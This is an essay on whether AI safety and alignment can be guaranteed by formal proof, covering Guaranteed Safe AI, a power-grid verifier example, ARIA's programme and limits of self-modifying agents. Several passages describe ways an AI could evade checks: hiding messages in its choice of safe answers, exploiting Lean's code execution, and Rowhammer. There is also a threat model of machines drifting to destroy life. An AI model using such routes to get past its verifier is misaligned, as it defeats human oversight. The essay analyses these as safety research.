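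Some philosophers accept one of these conclusions. Eckersley thinks it would currently be irresponsible to build such a conclusion into an AI, because people are so uncertain and have no political agreement. He argues that learning values from human choices does not solve the problem, because those choices contain the same conflicts.

He proposes making the system uncertain instead. It could leave some comparisons open, but it must leave at least two in the cycle open, because if only one is open, the others settle it. Or it could assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one condition has a 25% or higher chance of being violated. For a cycle of n conditions, the bound is 1/n.

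The theorem rules out a complete ranking that respects all four conditions, but a proof of safety doesn't need a complete ranking. A specification can divide behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, and the assistant that sells the car never has to decide how many people should exist. Eckersley points out that some systems do face such choices, such as those that help a health service divide money and doctors' time between people whose length of life, quality of life and fertility are at stake. Even then, engineers could try to verify that the system never picks an option that every plausible ranking puts below another, and that it leaves the remaining choices to people. That guarantee would be useful but would not cover the hardest decisions.

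### Principles from a fair process

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) accept that people will keep disagreeing about values, and propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. They object to the popular target of being "helpful, honest and harmless" because it gives too little guidance and nobody has justified it to the people AI affects.

Google DeepMind (2020) describes three processes that Gabriel had suggested earlier. The first is to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs already share. The second is to combine people's views by a method such as voting. The third is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their future position in society, so they cannot favour themselves. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* notes that the public can judge principles more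 easily than a large dataset of individual decisions.

Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but says it only moves the problem, because people must now agree on what makes a process fair. People do disagree about that. CERTAIN's *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* summarises a paper finding that democratic procedures are harder to defend than people usually think, and that neither experts alone nor the public alone should decide. The paper proposes combining expert judgement with public participation and institutional safeguards. The AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* describes a talk arguing that a fair procedure should give stronger claims more weight.

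Despite Großmann's objection, a fair process could settle who has the authority to choose the target. People who disagree about a law often accept it because they accept how a parliament passed it, even though they might never agree on how parliaments should work.

The bigger problem for verification is that such a process produces principles in ordinary language, which people have to interpret. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who rate AI responses to judges, because they have to apply abstract principles that are ambiguous and conflict with each other. For example, two raters may prefer different responses because one gives more priority to reducing a patient's anxiety. The paper argues that current methods give raters too much discretion with too little scrutiny. A proof can't leave room for this discretion, because its specification has to give a definite verdict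 on every case it covers. Anyone who turns a principle into a formula therefore has to make choices that the fair process left open.

### Whether "do not cause mass death" can be written formally

A narrow prohibition, such as a ban on an AI killing millions of people, avoids most of these disagreements because almost everyone accepts it. Yudkowsky asks for something close to this, although he does not demand a proof. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that safety should come before morality when a catastrophe is at stake, partly because extinction is irreversible and nobody can be sure that an AI has the right moral rules.

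"No more than a million people may die" will not work as a specification, because about 60 million people die every year anyway. The specification has to compare the world with the system to the world without it. Let M be the event that some single disaster kills at least a million people within ten years. Let π be the way the system behaves over that time, π₀ the baseline, and W a world model, meaning a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The prohibition is then

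$$\Pr\nolimits_W(M \mid \pi) - \Pr\nolimits_W(M \mid \pi_0) \le \delta$$

where δ (delta) is the largest permitted increase in the risk.

So the prohibition can be written formally, but someone has to decide how to fill in each symbol. Setting δ to zero would rule out almost any useful system, because nearly all of them slightly raise the risk of some disaster. D’Alessandro describes a similar problem with a ban on ever causing harm. He notes that every action influences countless later events, some of them harmful, and he doubts that such a ban would permit an AI to do anything. A δ above zero, such as one in a million, would have to be justified.

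The choice of baseline can make the rule meaningless. Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity grid, and the baseline is a grid that nobody runs. If an unattended grid would cause a mass-death disaster with 90% probability, an AI that causes one with 90% probability passes. The rule is much stricter if the baseline is the engineers who ran the grid before.

The world model, W, is the hardest part to specify. Deaths are easy to count afterwards, but W has to predict them from a system's outputs, including what people do after reading those outputs. Großmann makes a related objection to the idea that alignment should prevent only catastrophes. He says this assumes that people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, although small changes in a complex society can combine in unforeseeable ways. The formula does not have to list those risks, because M covers a million deaths from any cause.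 But the proof relies on W, so it could be worthless if W misses a way that disaster could happen. Specifications for physical systems such as aircraft controllers are easier to write because they concern a few measurable quantities.

Enforcing a rule is a separate problem from specifying it. Gabriel wrote in 2020 that the most promising way to train a system under constraints required specifying them fully in advance, and tended to satisfy them only approximately.

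A system that obeyed the rule perfectly could still kill 900,000 people, or start a disaster that kills nobody until the eleventh year. It could lie, steal, or take over every government while keeping everyone alive. It could also make everyone infertile, which would eventually end humanity without killing anyone.

Engineers can close some of these gaps by adding rules with a lower threshold or a longer period. But a rule against taking power or deceiving people needs a definition of power or deception, which is much harder to write than a count of deaths. The rule against mass death is easier to specify than human values because it ignores almost everything people value. It could still be worth having, as long as nobody mistakes it for verified alignment.

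### Aligned parts and the whole they make

Großmann's third claim applies even if one system is perfectly specified. Suppose 1,000 companies each deploy a system that raises the risk of mass death by at most one in 100,000. Each system may pass its own test, but if the risks add up, together they raise the risk by up to 1%. Interactions between systems can raise it further, because one system may respond to another in a way that neither system's proof covers.

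Sometimes actions cause a problem together even though none of them is wrong individually. Großmann notes that public offices rely on the time and money it takes to write hundreds of applications, and that AI removes this obstacle. If 1,000 people's assistants each file one honest application on the same day with an office that can handle 200 a day, the office cannot cope, even though every assistant has done what its user wanted.

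Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behave worse than their members. By his account, Shen and colleagues built organisations from agents trained to follow the ethical principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents' tendency to conform can push a population towards the opposite of its members' default opinion. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites showed that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies therefore support the claim that safety training doesn't carry over to groups more strongly than the claim that perfectly aligned agents would fail together.

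Alignment can be lost when systems are combined, but some properties still hold, and Melo and colleagues' method requires a proof that they do. In the public office example, a designer could give each of the 1,000 assistants a quota of one application every five days and stagger the days so that the office receives exactly 200 a day. The guarantee then covers the whole group, but only if someone knows how many assistants there are and can enforce the quota on all of them, including those that other companies run.

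## Building systems that come with a proof

Engineers can sometimes avoid the worst-case theorems by choosing a narrow task and designing the system so that a proof is possible. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. Both also contributed to a more cautious version, which Dalrymple and colleagues named Guaranteed Safe AI. It allows other routes, such as extracting a readable program from a trained network and proving properties of that program.

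### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. The *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and the *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the outputs before anything acts on them, and issues a certificate if they meet the specification according to the world model.

As with Melo and colleagues' output filter, nobody needs to understand how the AI works, because the proof is about what the AI proposes to do. The proof needs a world model because most dangers lie in the outcomes of those proposals. A verifier can check "the valve never opens more than halfway" directly from the AI's outputs, but "the tank never overflows" also depends on how fast water flows in, which the world model has to describe.

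Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: a model proved consistent with physical law; 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
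| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: a panel of human judges; 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties; 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | 7: everything people want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests; 4: an automated search for failures | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has missed; 9: a proved upper bound on the failure probability; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

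"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level in one part does not make up for a low level in another, so a level 9 proof based on a level 1 simulator is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

Engineers already write world models by hand for some machines, such as aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that for more complicated surroundings, language models could write the world model as a program, which human experts would audit. They expect the first such systems to be expensive and later ones much cheaper, because developers could reuse the specifications and proof methods, but not test results.

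### A controller for a power grid

Suppose an AI controls the power stations and batteries of a national grid that runs at 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when the stations supply more power than people use and falls when they supply less. If the frequency moves too far from 50 Hz, equipment shuts down and there may be a blackout. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real grid is far more complicated.

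Let x be the frequency minus 50. The specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The world model describes what happens in each step of a few seconds:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1$$

Here u is the change that the AI's action causes, and w is the change from everything else, such as people switching on kettles or the wind dropping.

The grid also has a simple backup controller. It takes two steps to start, and then pushes the frequency back towards 50 by up to 0.2 per step. Engineers prove in advance that if the backup takes over while x is between −0.3 and 0.3, the frequency never leaves the permitted range. During the first two steps, x can drift by at most 0.2, so it reaches 0.5 at worst. After that, the backup can correct 0.2 per step while the drift adds at most 0.1, so the frequency returns to near 50 and stays there.

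The AI's proposals then go through the following steps:

1. The frequency is 50.10, so x is 0.10. The AI proposes to leave some wind turbines running, which would raise the frequency by 0.05.
2. The verifier adds the possible drift and finds that x will next be between 0.05 and 0.25.
3. The backup could safely take over anywhere in that range, so the verifier certifies the action. The certificate consists of this calculation and the earlier proof about the backup, and a separate program can check it.
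4. The grid carries out the action, and the AI makes its next proposal.

If the AI proposes an action that raises the frequency by 0.15 instead, x could reach 0.35. That is well within the permitted range, but the verifier rejects the action because two more steps of drift could take x to 0.55 before the backup takes effect. The backup takes over immediately, while x is still 0.10.

In general, the verifier certifies an action only if

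$$|x_t + u_t| \le 0.2, \quad\text{which implies}\quad |x_{t+1}| \le 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$$

Every certified action leaves the grid in a state from which the backup can recover, and the backup always starts from such a state. The grid therefore stays within its limits as long as the model is accurate, even though the verifier checks only one step ahead. The proof relies on an invariant, as the sorting proof does.

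Engineers call this a *simplex architecture*. Nobody has to prove that the AI runs the grid well or has good goals. If the AI does the job badly, the backup will run the grid most of the time, which may waste money but will not cause a blackout.

A proof about a real grid would be much harder to find, because thousands of parts affect each other. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, says that finding a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She suggests using *neural certificates* instead, where an AI learns a function that measures how far the system is from where it should be, and a checker confirms that the function's value keeps falling. In the example, the distance from 50 Hz is such a function once the backup is working. These functions can be very hard to find, but they are much easier to check.

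### Models that are sound without being exact

The world model in the example doesn't predict when people will switch on their kettles. It only puts a limit on the combined effect of everything the AI does not control. Such a model is a *sound over-approximation*, which means that the outcomes it allows include every outcome that could really occur:

$$\text{real outcomes of } (x,u) \;\subseteq\; \text{outcomes the model allows for } (x,u)$$

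If everything in the larger set is acceptable, everything in the smaller set is too. Cleaveland and colleagues used the same idea when they let the approaching aircraft make its own decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way too. The model would list a range of things each person might do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe whichever they choose.

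The disadvantage is that the verifier also rejects some safe actions. Suppose the engineers allow for a drift of up to W per step instead of 0.1. The backup can then recover only if x is within 0.5 − 2W of zero when it takes over, so the verifier certifies an action only if

$$|x_t + u_t| \le 0.5 - 3W$$

When W is 0.1, the limit is 0.2, but when W is 0.17, the limit is negative and the verifier rejects every action. Engineers who know little about the drift must therefore choose between a large W that blocks every action and a small W that may be wrong. Writing a sound model is easy, because a model that allows any outcome is sound, but writing one that is also precise enough to permit useful actions is much harder.

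If a storm disconnects two power stations and the frequency drops by 0.3 in one step, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares the world with the model and disables the AI when the two don't match. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, which is the answer to some critics who ask why a guaranteed system would need a monitor.

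In this example, however, the proof about the backup relies on the same limit on drift, so the backup might fail too. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a backup that needs weaker assumptions and tries to achieve less. A grid's last resort might be to cut off some customers to prevent a national blackout.

### Objections about biology, people and specifications

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software testing tool and likes formal verification, but he turned down an offer to co-author the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather list the possible threats and examine each one directly.

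Supporters reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. This is an advantage because a regulator can then challenge, for example, the assumption that drift never exceeds 0.1, but it does not help with assumptions that nobody noticed making.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to prevent this. This argument is weaker than it looks because the AI has to predict the results of only one plan, while the verifier needs a model that works for every plan the AI might propose. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot read or check.

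The two sides disagree most about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should have to prove that it is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because researchers do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Other critics point out that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while the human body has about 36 trillion cells.

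Supporters answer that showing a virus cannot infect people would not require simulating a whole body. It would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that error would be safer than approving a dangerous virus.

That makes the problem much smaller, although supporters admit that it is still too hard for current science. The test also doesn't cover DNA that is harmful in other ways, such as a gene for a toxin. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more modest goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Engineers could probably build one much sooner, but it would not stop anyone from making other pathogens.

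Human psychology is even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot will never manipulate anyone, a verifier would need a sound model of how people react to what they read. A sound model has to include every reaction that some reader might have, even the unlikely ones. Under such a model, almost any message could lead to harm, so the verifier would reject nearly all of them.

Supporters largely accept this. They recommend the method for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well, not for chatbots or problems that depend on what one individual will do. Critics complain that advocates cite general-purpose AI to argue that guarantees are necessary, but narrow, well-understood systems to argue that they are feasible. That is a fair complaint against the claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI, but Dalrymple and colleagues recommend proof as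 one of several approaches and say that partial successes would be useful.

A very capable AI might also get around the verifier by hiding a message in its choice among several safe answers. Supporters suggest requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or refuse. Critics ask how much valuable work has exactly one correct answer. Sorting a list of distinct items does, but planning a railway timetable does not. A weaker rule would limit how much information the AI's choice can carry.

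Critics also doubt that engineers can write a specification worth proving. Supporters reply that a specification only needs to state which conditions a particular system must avoid, not everything people value. This works well for a power grid, where a meter can measure the dangerous condition, but less well for a laboratory. In the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Hatfield-Dodds invites readers to write a specification for a biology lab that blocks unsafe outcomes but allows the legitimate research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on biosecurity.

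Finally, a provable system may not be able to compete. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary, readable software will ever match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. In the comments on their essay, Omohundro answers that an AI that cannot prove its actions safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter replies that such a rule would be cripplingly uncompetitive if it covered every dangerous use. Governments could still impose it on a few industries, as they already require safety certification for aircraft.

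### The bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro list 14 projects that could show that provable safety works, including a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would succeed. He staked $10,000 against $1,000 from one of the authors, apparently Goldhaber, since Omohundro said that he does not bet. They agreed on these terms:

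- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a design with a proof that it cannot be picked mechanically, and made at least three working copies.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and people who try to pick the lock must be able to study it in advance.
- If the lock exists, Hatfield-Dodds loses if experts have made credible attempts to pick it by the end of 2027 and all have failed. He wins if anyone succeeds.
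- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or no expert makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.
- The team that runs the forum LessWrong settles disputes.

The person who took the bet later put his chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. He did not concede, since he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. The first deadline is the end of 2026, so the bet is still open.

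A lock is a good test because it is small and cheap but physical. The designer has to model its metal parts and define "picking". One commenter asked whether an electronic key that senses the lock's parts and adjusts its shape would count as a pick. If the proof covers only ordinary picks, such a device could open the lock even if the proof is correct.

However, Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody tries to build the lock, which seems the most likely outcome. His win would then be evidence that supporters have not produced the demonstration they called for, but only weak evidence that they couldn't.

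### What engineers have proved so far

The best-known large proof is about seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls how programs use memory and other hardware. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave only in ways the specification allows. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building tools, while developing the kernel took about two. At that rate, proving a million lines correct would take about 2,300 person-years, roughly six times as long as at the pace of the Java sorting proof. The team expected a second kernel to take much less work.

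The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code all worked correctly. But on many memory chips, a program can change data it has no permission to touch by repeatedly reading nearby memory, an attack known as Rowhammer. A proof about C code does not rule this out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through weaknesses in the hardware, and they want proofs to cover the hardware too.

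Verified software can still be very hard to attack. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. One of the test systems was a helicopter that can carry a crew. The testers' failure is better evidence of real security than the proof alone, because they could also attack the proof's assumptions.

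Proofs about what a neural network has learned are at a much earlier stage. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running a network on every possible list soon takes too long, so they used what they had learned about the networks' internals to write shorter proofs. They tried 102 proof strategies.

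The better researchers understood a network, the tighter the bound they could prove with a short proof. But a trained network also contains many small irregularities with no pattern, and a short proof has to allow for the worst case of each one. These allowances add up and weaken the bound. The task was simple enough that an ordinary program for it is a few lines long and easy to prove correct, so this result is a long way from a useful proof about a language model. The difficulty of proving things about a trained network is also a good reason to verify an AI's proposals rather than the AI itself.

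### Proofs written by AI

Much of the cost of seL4 was specialists' time, and AI can now do some of their work. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic program verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year. When AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's team is using this method to produce a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

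These figures come from an advocate, and they measure how often AI succeeds at benchmark tasks, not how much work a complete proof of a large, useful system takes. Lummis (2026) points out in *GSAI Seminar March 2026* that the most impressive proofs by language models are of mathematical theorems, and that the same techniques do not carry over directly to verifying software. Even the best AI agent in *Vero* could not complete every software project. AI has clearly made some proofs much easier to write, but the work required for a project like seL4 may not have fallen by the same proportion.

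Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small program can check every step. Tegmark says such a checker needs only about 300 lines of Python. But the larger tools people use to write proofs, such as Lean, are less safe. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* warns that a Lean file can run almost any program while Lean is processing it, before the finished proof exists. Someone who receives a proof from an untrusted AI should therefore process it on an isolated computer and check the result with a separate program.

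Producing proofs more easily does not make specifications or world models more accurate. In the grid example, an AI might write the proof about the backup in seconds, but someone would still have to measure how far the frequency can drift. Ammann expects that people will mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions. AI can help by finding surprising cases that a specification permits, but people have to decide whether those cases are acceptable.

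### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, was the programme's first director. According to Ammann, who succeeded him, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs.

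ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning this required. In November 2025, it cancelled that part of the programme shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than he expected and that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no applicant. The £18 million went towards better tools for writing and checking proofs.

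ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems. The original idea was to offer a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that risky, dual-use AI might not become openly available. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

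None of this shows that a gatekeeper cannot work. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before choosing a team to do it, so nobody built a full gatekeeper to test. In explaining the cancellation, Dalrymple was, if anything, optimistic about the technology. The programme's bigger problems were adoption and timing, because a gatekeeper does nothing about powerful models that people already run without one.

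The 2026 thesis sets a more modest goal for controlling AI but a more ambitious one for using it to write proofs. Ammann wants to build an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents produce verified software, starting with cybersecurity. She still hopes to extend it to energy grids, supply chains and medical devices, but the programme is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

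Under its latest call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme funds teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. The builders must state which attacks their proofs cover and what the proofs assume. A verified firewall's protection would not depend on attackers agreeing to use a verified AI, though the firewall would not make anyone's AI aligned.

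## Whether a guarantee can be permanent

A verified firewall protects a water system only while the assumptions of its proof hold, and they could fail in any year. A permanent guarantee requires them to hold in every future year, so even a very small yearly risk of failure matters.

### Yearly risks that add up

The *hazard rate* is the probability that a disaster happens in a given period if none has happened before it. If the hazard rate in year t is h_t, the chance of getting through the first n years without a disaster is

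$$S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

If the risk of disaster stays constant at 0.1% a year, the chance of no disaster in 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 10,000 years it is about 1 in 22,000, and it tends to zero as the period grows. At a constant risk of one in a billion a year, the chance falls much more slowly but still tends to zero.

The chance can stay above zero for all time only if the yearly risk keeps falling, and it has to fall fast enough. For small risks, 1 − h is very close to e^(−h), so

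$$S_n \approx e^{-(h_1 + h_2 + \cdots + h_n)}$$

As long as no single year's risk is 100%, the chance of never having a disaster is above zero if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and falls smoothly, halving every ten years. The risks then add up to about 0.15, which leaves an 86% chance of no disaster ever.

An annual risk equal to 1% divided by the year number (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on) also keeps falling, but the sum of the annual risks grows without limit. The table compares the three cases.

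| Yearly risk | No disaster in 100 years | In 1,000 years | In a million years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1%, halving every ten years | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 1% divided by the year number | 95% | 93% | 87% | 0 |

In the last case, disaster is certain eventually, but the chance of having avoided it stays above 50% for about 7 × 10²⁹ years, far longer than the universe's current age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. For more than a million years, this case is safer than the one with a permanent guarantee. Showing that a safeguard must eventually fail therefore establishes very little without an estimate of how soon.

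People usually don't know the hazard rate, which also changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safeguard is sound and never fails, and a 50% chance that it fails at a rate of 0.2% a year. The risk in the first year is 0.1%, as in the first row of the table. But the chance of no disaster in 1,000 years is about 57%, and over longer periods it never falls below 50%.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the goal *existential security*, a state in which the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction, is low and stays low. The risk does not have to reach zero, but a one-off reduction is not enough. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe falls to about 37% after 1,000 years. Cutting the risk to 0.01% a year only delays that point to 10,000 years. People would have to keep finding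 and removing dangers faster than new ones appear, and the spread of AI to many actors makes this harder.

### Agents that approve their successors

An AI system may not stay the same for long if it can rewrite itself or design its replacement. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagined an agent that takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. The agent then considers replacing itself with a faster successor that uses the same axioms and the same rule. It would like to reason as follows:

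1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves to be safe is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent cannot prove the second step. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for any statement φ and any T that includes basic arithmetic,

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves "if } T \text{ proves } \varphi\text{, then } \varphi\text{"},\ \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

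By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that opening valve 7 is safe, then opening valve 7 is safe" only if T can already prove that opening valve 7 is safe. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each of its successor's actions is safe, including those in situations that neither of them has met. Replacing "opening valve 7 is safe" with "0 = 1" gives Gödel's result that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

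The agent can get past this by using stronger axioms than its successor. If it uses T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor is weaker, and can only approve one that is weaker still. If an agent starts with ten layers of this assumption, it can begin a chain of ten successors, but the tenth cannot approve an eleventh.

Researchers have found partial ways around this. Some constructions let each agent trust the next without losing strength, but agents that trust their successors too freely can fall into the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that has to press a button at some point puts it off because it trusts its successor to press it. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that uses probabilities instead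 of proofs to judge mathematical statements and learns, in the long run, to trust its own later judgements. But there is no useful limit on how long this takes, and the method needs far too much computation to be practical.

The obstacle only stops an agent from proving that its own kind of reasoning can be trusted, and the people who built the agent had to trust T for other reasons anyway. Suppose they want to replace their proof checker with a faster one. They need to prove only that the new checker accepts no proof the old one would reject, rather than that everything it accepts is true. Löb's theorem does not prevent T from proving this relation between the two programs.

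### Whether a verified property survives self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita asks a more general question. Suppose a fixed rule Φ turns each program into its next version. Can any procedure determine whether a change will preserve a program's safety? The paper proves that, for many rules, none can. It defines the set

$$\{\,s:\ s \text{ is safe} \iff \Phi(s) \text{ is safe}\,\}$$

and shows that no procedure can correctly decide which programs belong to it, if two conditions hold. A program that never produces any output must count as unsafe both before and after the change, and at least one safe program must become unsafe. Whether a change preserves safety is then a non-trivial property of what a program does, so Rice's theorem applies.

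The paper concludes that even if a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer on every input, and the change removes its answer to every input except 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so if we know that a program is safe, we also know that its next version won't be. The question is undecidable only when we don't know whether the original program is safe.

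The conclusion holds for some other rules. Suppose each system contains the text of some program T, and the change turns the system into one that runs T and does harm if T stops. Predicting whether a safe system stays safe then requires solving the halting problem. Developers who let a system rewrite itself without restriction should therefore not expect a general method for predicting the result.

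Gumbau Mezquita also claims that a system's safety can be certified permanently only if the system stops changing what it computes, and so stops being general. A counterexample is a chess program that can rewrite all its code except a final step that blocks illegal moves. It could play differently every day forever, and a short proof would show that every version makes only legal moves. The power grid in the previous section is protected in the same way. The AI that proposes actions can change freely, as long as it cannot change the verifier or the backup controller.

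The paper partly concedes this, saying that its theorem may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, although this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. It is unclear how much capacity would be lost. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to make illegal moves, but nobody knows which part of a general-purpose AI would have to stay fixed to keep it safe.

### Proving each version safe before it runs

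If a system is allowed to run a new version only after a sound checker has accepted a proof that the new version is safe, nobody has to predict which changes will preserve safety. Every version that runs will be safe if the first version is safe and nothing can bypass the checker. The system may get stuck if it cannot prove that a useful improvement is safe, but then it keeps running the old version.

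Each new version also has to wait until the checker has finished examining it, or an unverified system will be acting in the meantime. A company that updates its model every day and needs six hours to check each version would run unverified software for a quarter of the time if it deployed each version immediately.

Certifying each version of a system separately can guarantee that no unsafe version ever runs, which is the guarantee most people want. Gumbau Mezquita objects that separate certificates never guarantee that the system will stay safe. That is true if "stay safe" means that someone can tell today what every later version will be like.

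The paper also argues that using AIs to supervise other AIs leads to an infinite regress, because a supervisor that can fully judge a general AI must itself be a general AI and so needs its own supervisor. This would be a serious problem if the supervisor had to understand the system. But if the system supplies a proof, a small proof checker is enough, and the checker never has to modify itself.

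Many developers would rather rely on tests than on proofs. Gumbau Mezquita thinks current industry practice most resembles a cycle in which developers certify a version with 99.9% confidence, let it change, and certify it again. Even if 99.9% confidence meant that each version had only a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that the first 1,000 versions were all safe would be about 37%, as with the constant yearly risk. Gumbau Mezquita also constructs a sequence of systems that pass every test at every stage but always fail on the next input beyond the tests. Like Arvan's argument, this shows that such a sequence is possible, but not that it is likely.

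Proofs do not remove the yearly risk either. Suppose a system changes once a day, and a hardware fault lets an unsafe version through in one of every million changes. The chance of getting through 1,000 years is then about 69%, and it approaches zero over longer periods. A mistake in the checker's logic would be there from the start, so it adds one large initial risk instead of a yearly one. If there is such a mistake, a capable system that looks for it will probably find it. The specification can also become wrong over the centuries as the world it describes changes.

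### The argument that machines must drift

Remmelt Ellen, who wrote *The Control Problem*, argues that an AI would not stay safe even if its developers aligned it perfectly. Ellen credits the argument to Forrest Landry. It concerns machinery that learns and also makes all its own replacement parts, from the mines to the chip factories, without any people. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped to edit, sets the argument out in nine steps. They come down to six premises:

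1. No system can sense, model and correct all the effects of what it does.
2. When a system repairs, upgrades and copies itself, some of its parts will come to favour their own growth more than the system intended.
3. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
4. Keeping the original goals in place would take more control than any system can have.
5. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions.
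6. Machines will outcompete living things.

In support of the fifth premise, Ellen's essay notes that making a silicon chip requires heating silicon dioxide to over 1,400 °C, while people need roughly room temperature to live. The argument's conclusion is that the machines will eventually destroy all biological life, whatever goals they started with. Nobody has to intend this, just as the first feathered dinosaurs did not plan to fly. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, named after Ellen and Landry's term for this process, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

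Critics sometimes underestimate the premise about selection. If a system removes every harmful part it can detect, the harmful parts that remain are those it cannot detect. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compares these parts to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but some resist and can kill the patient.

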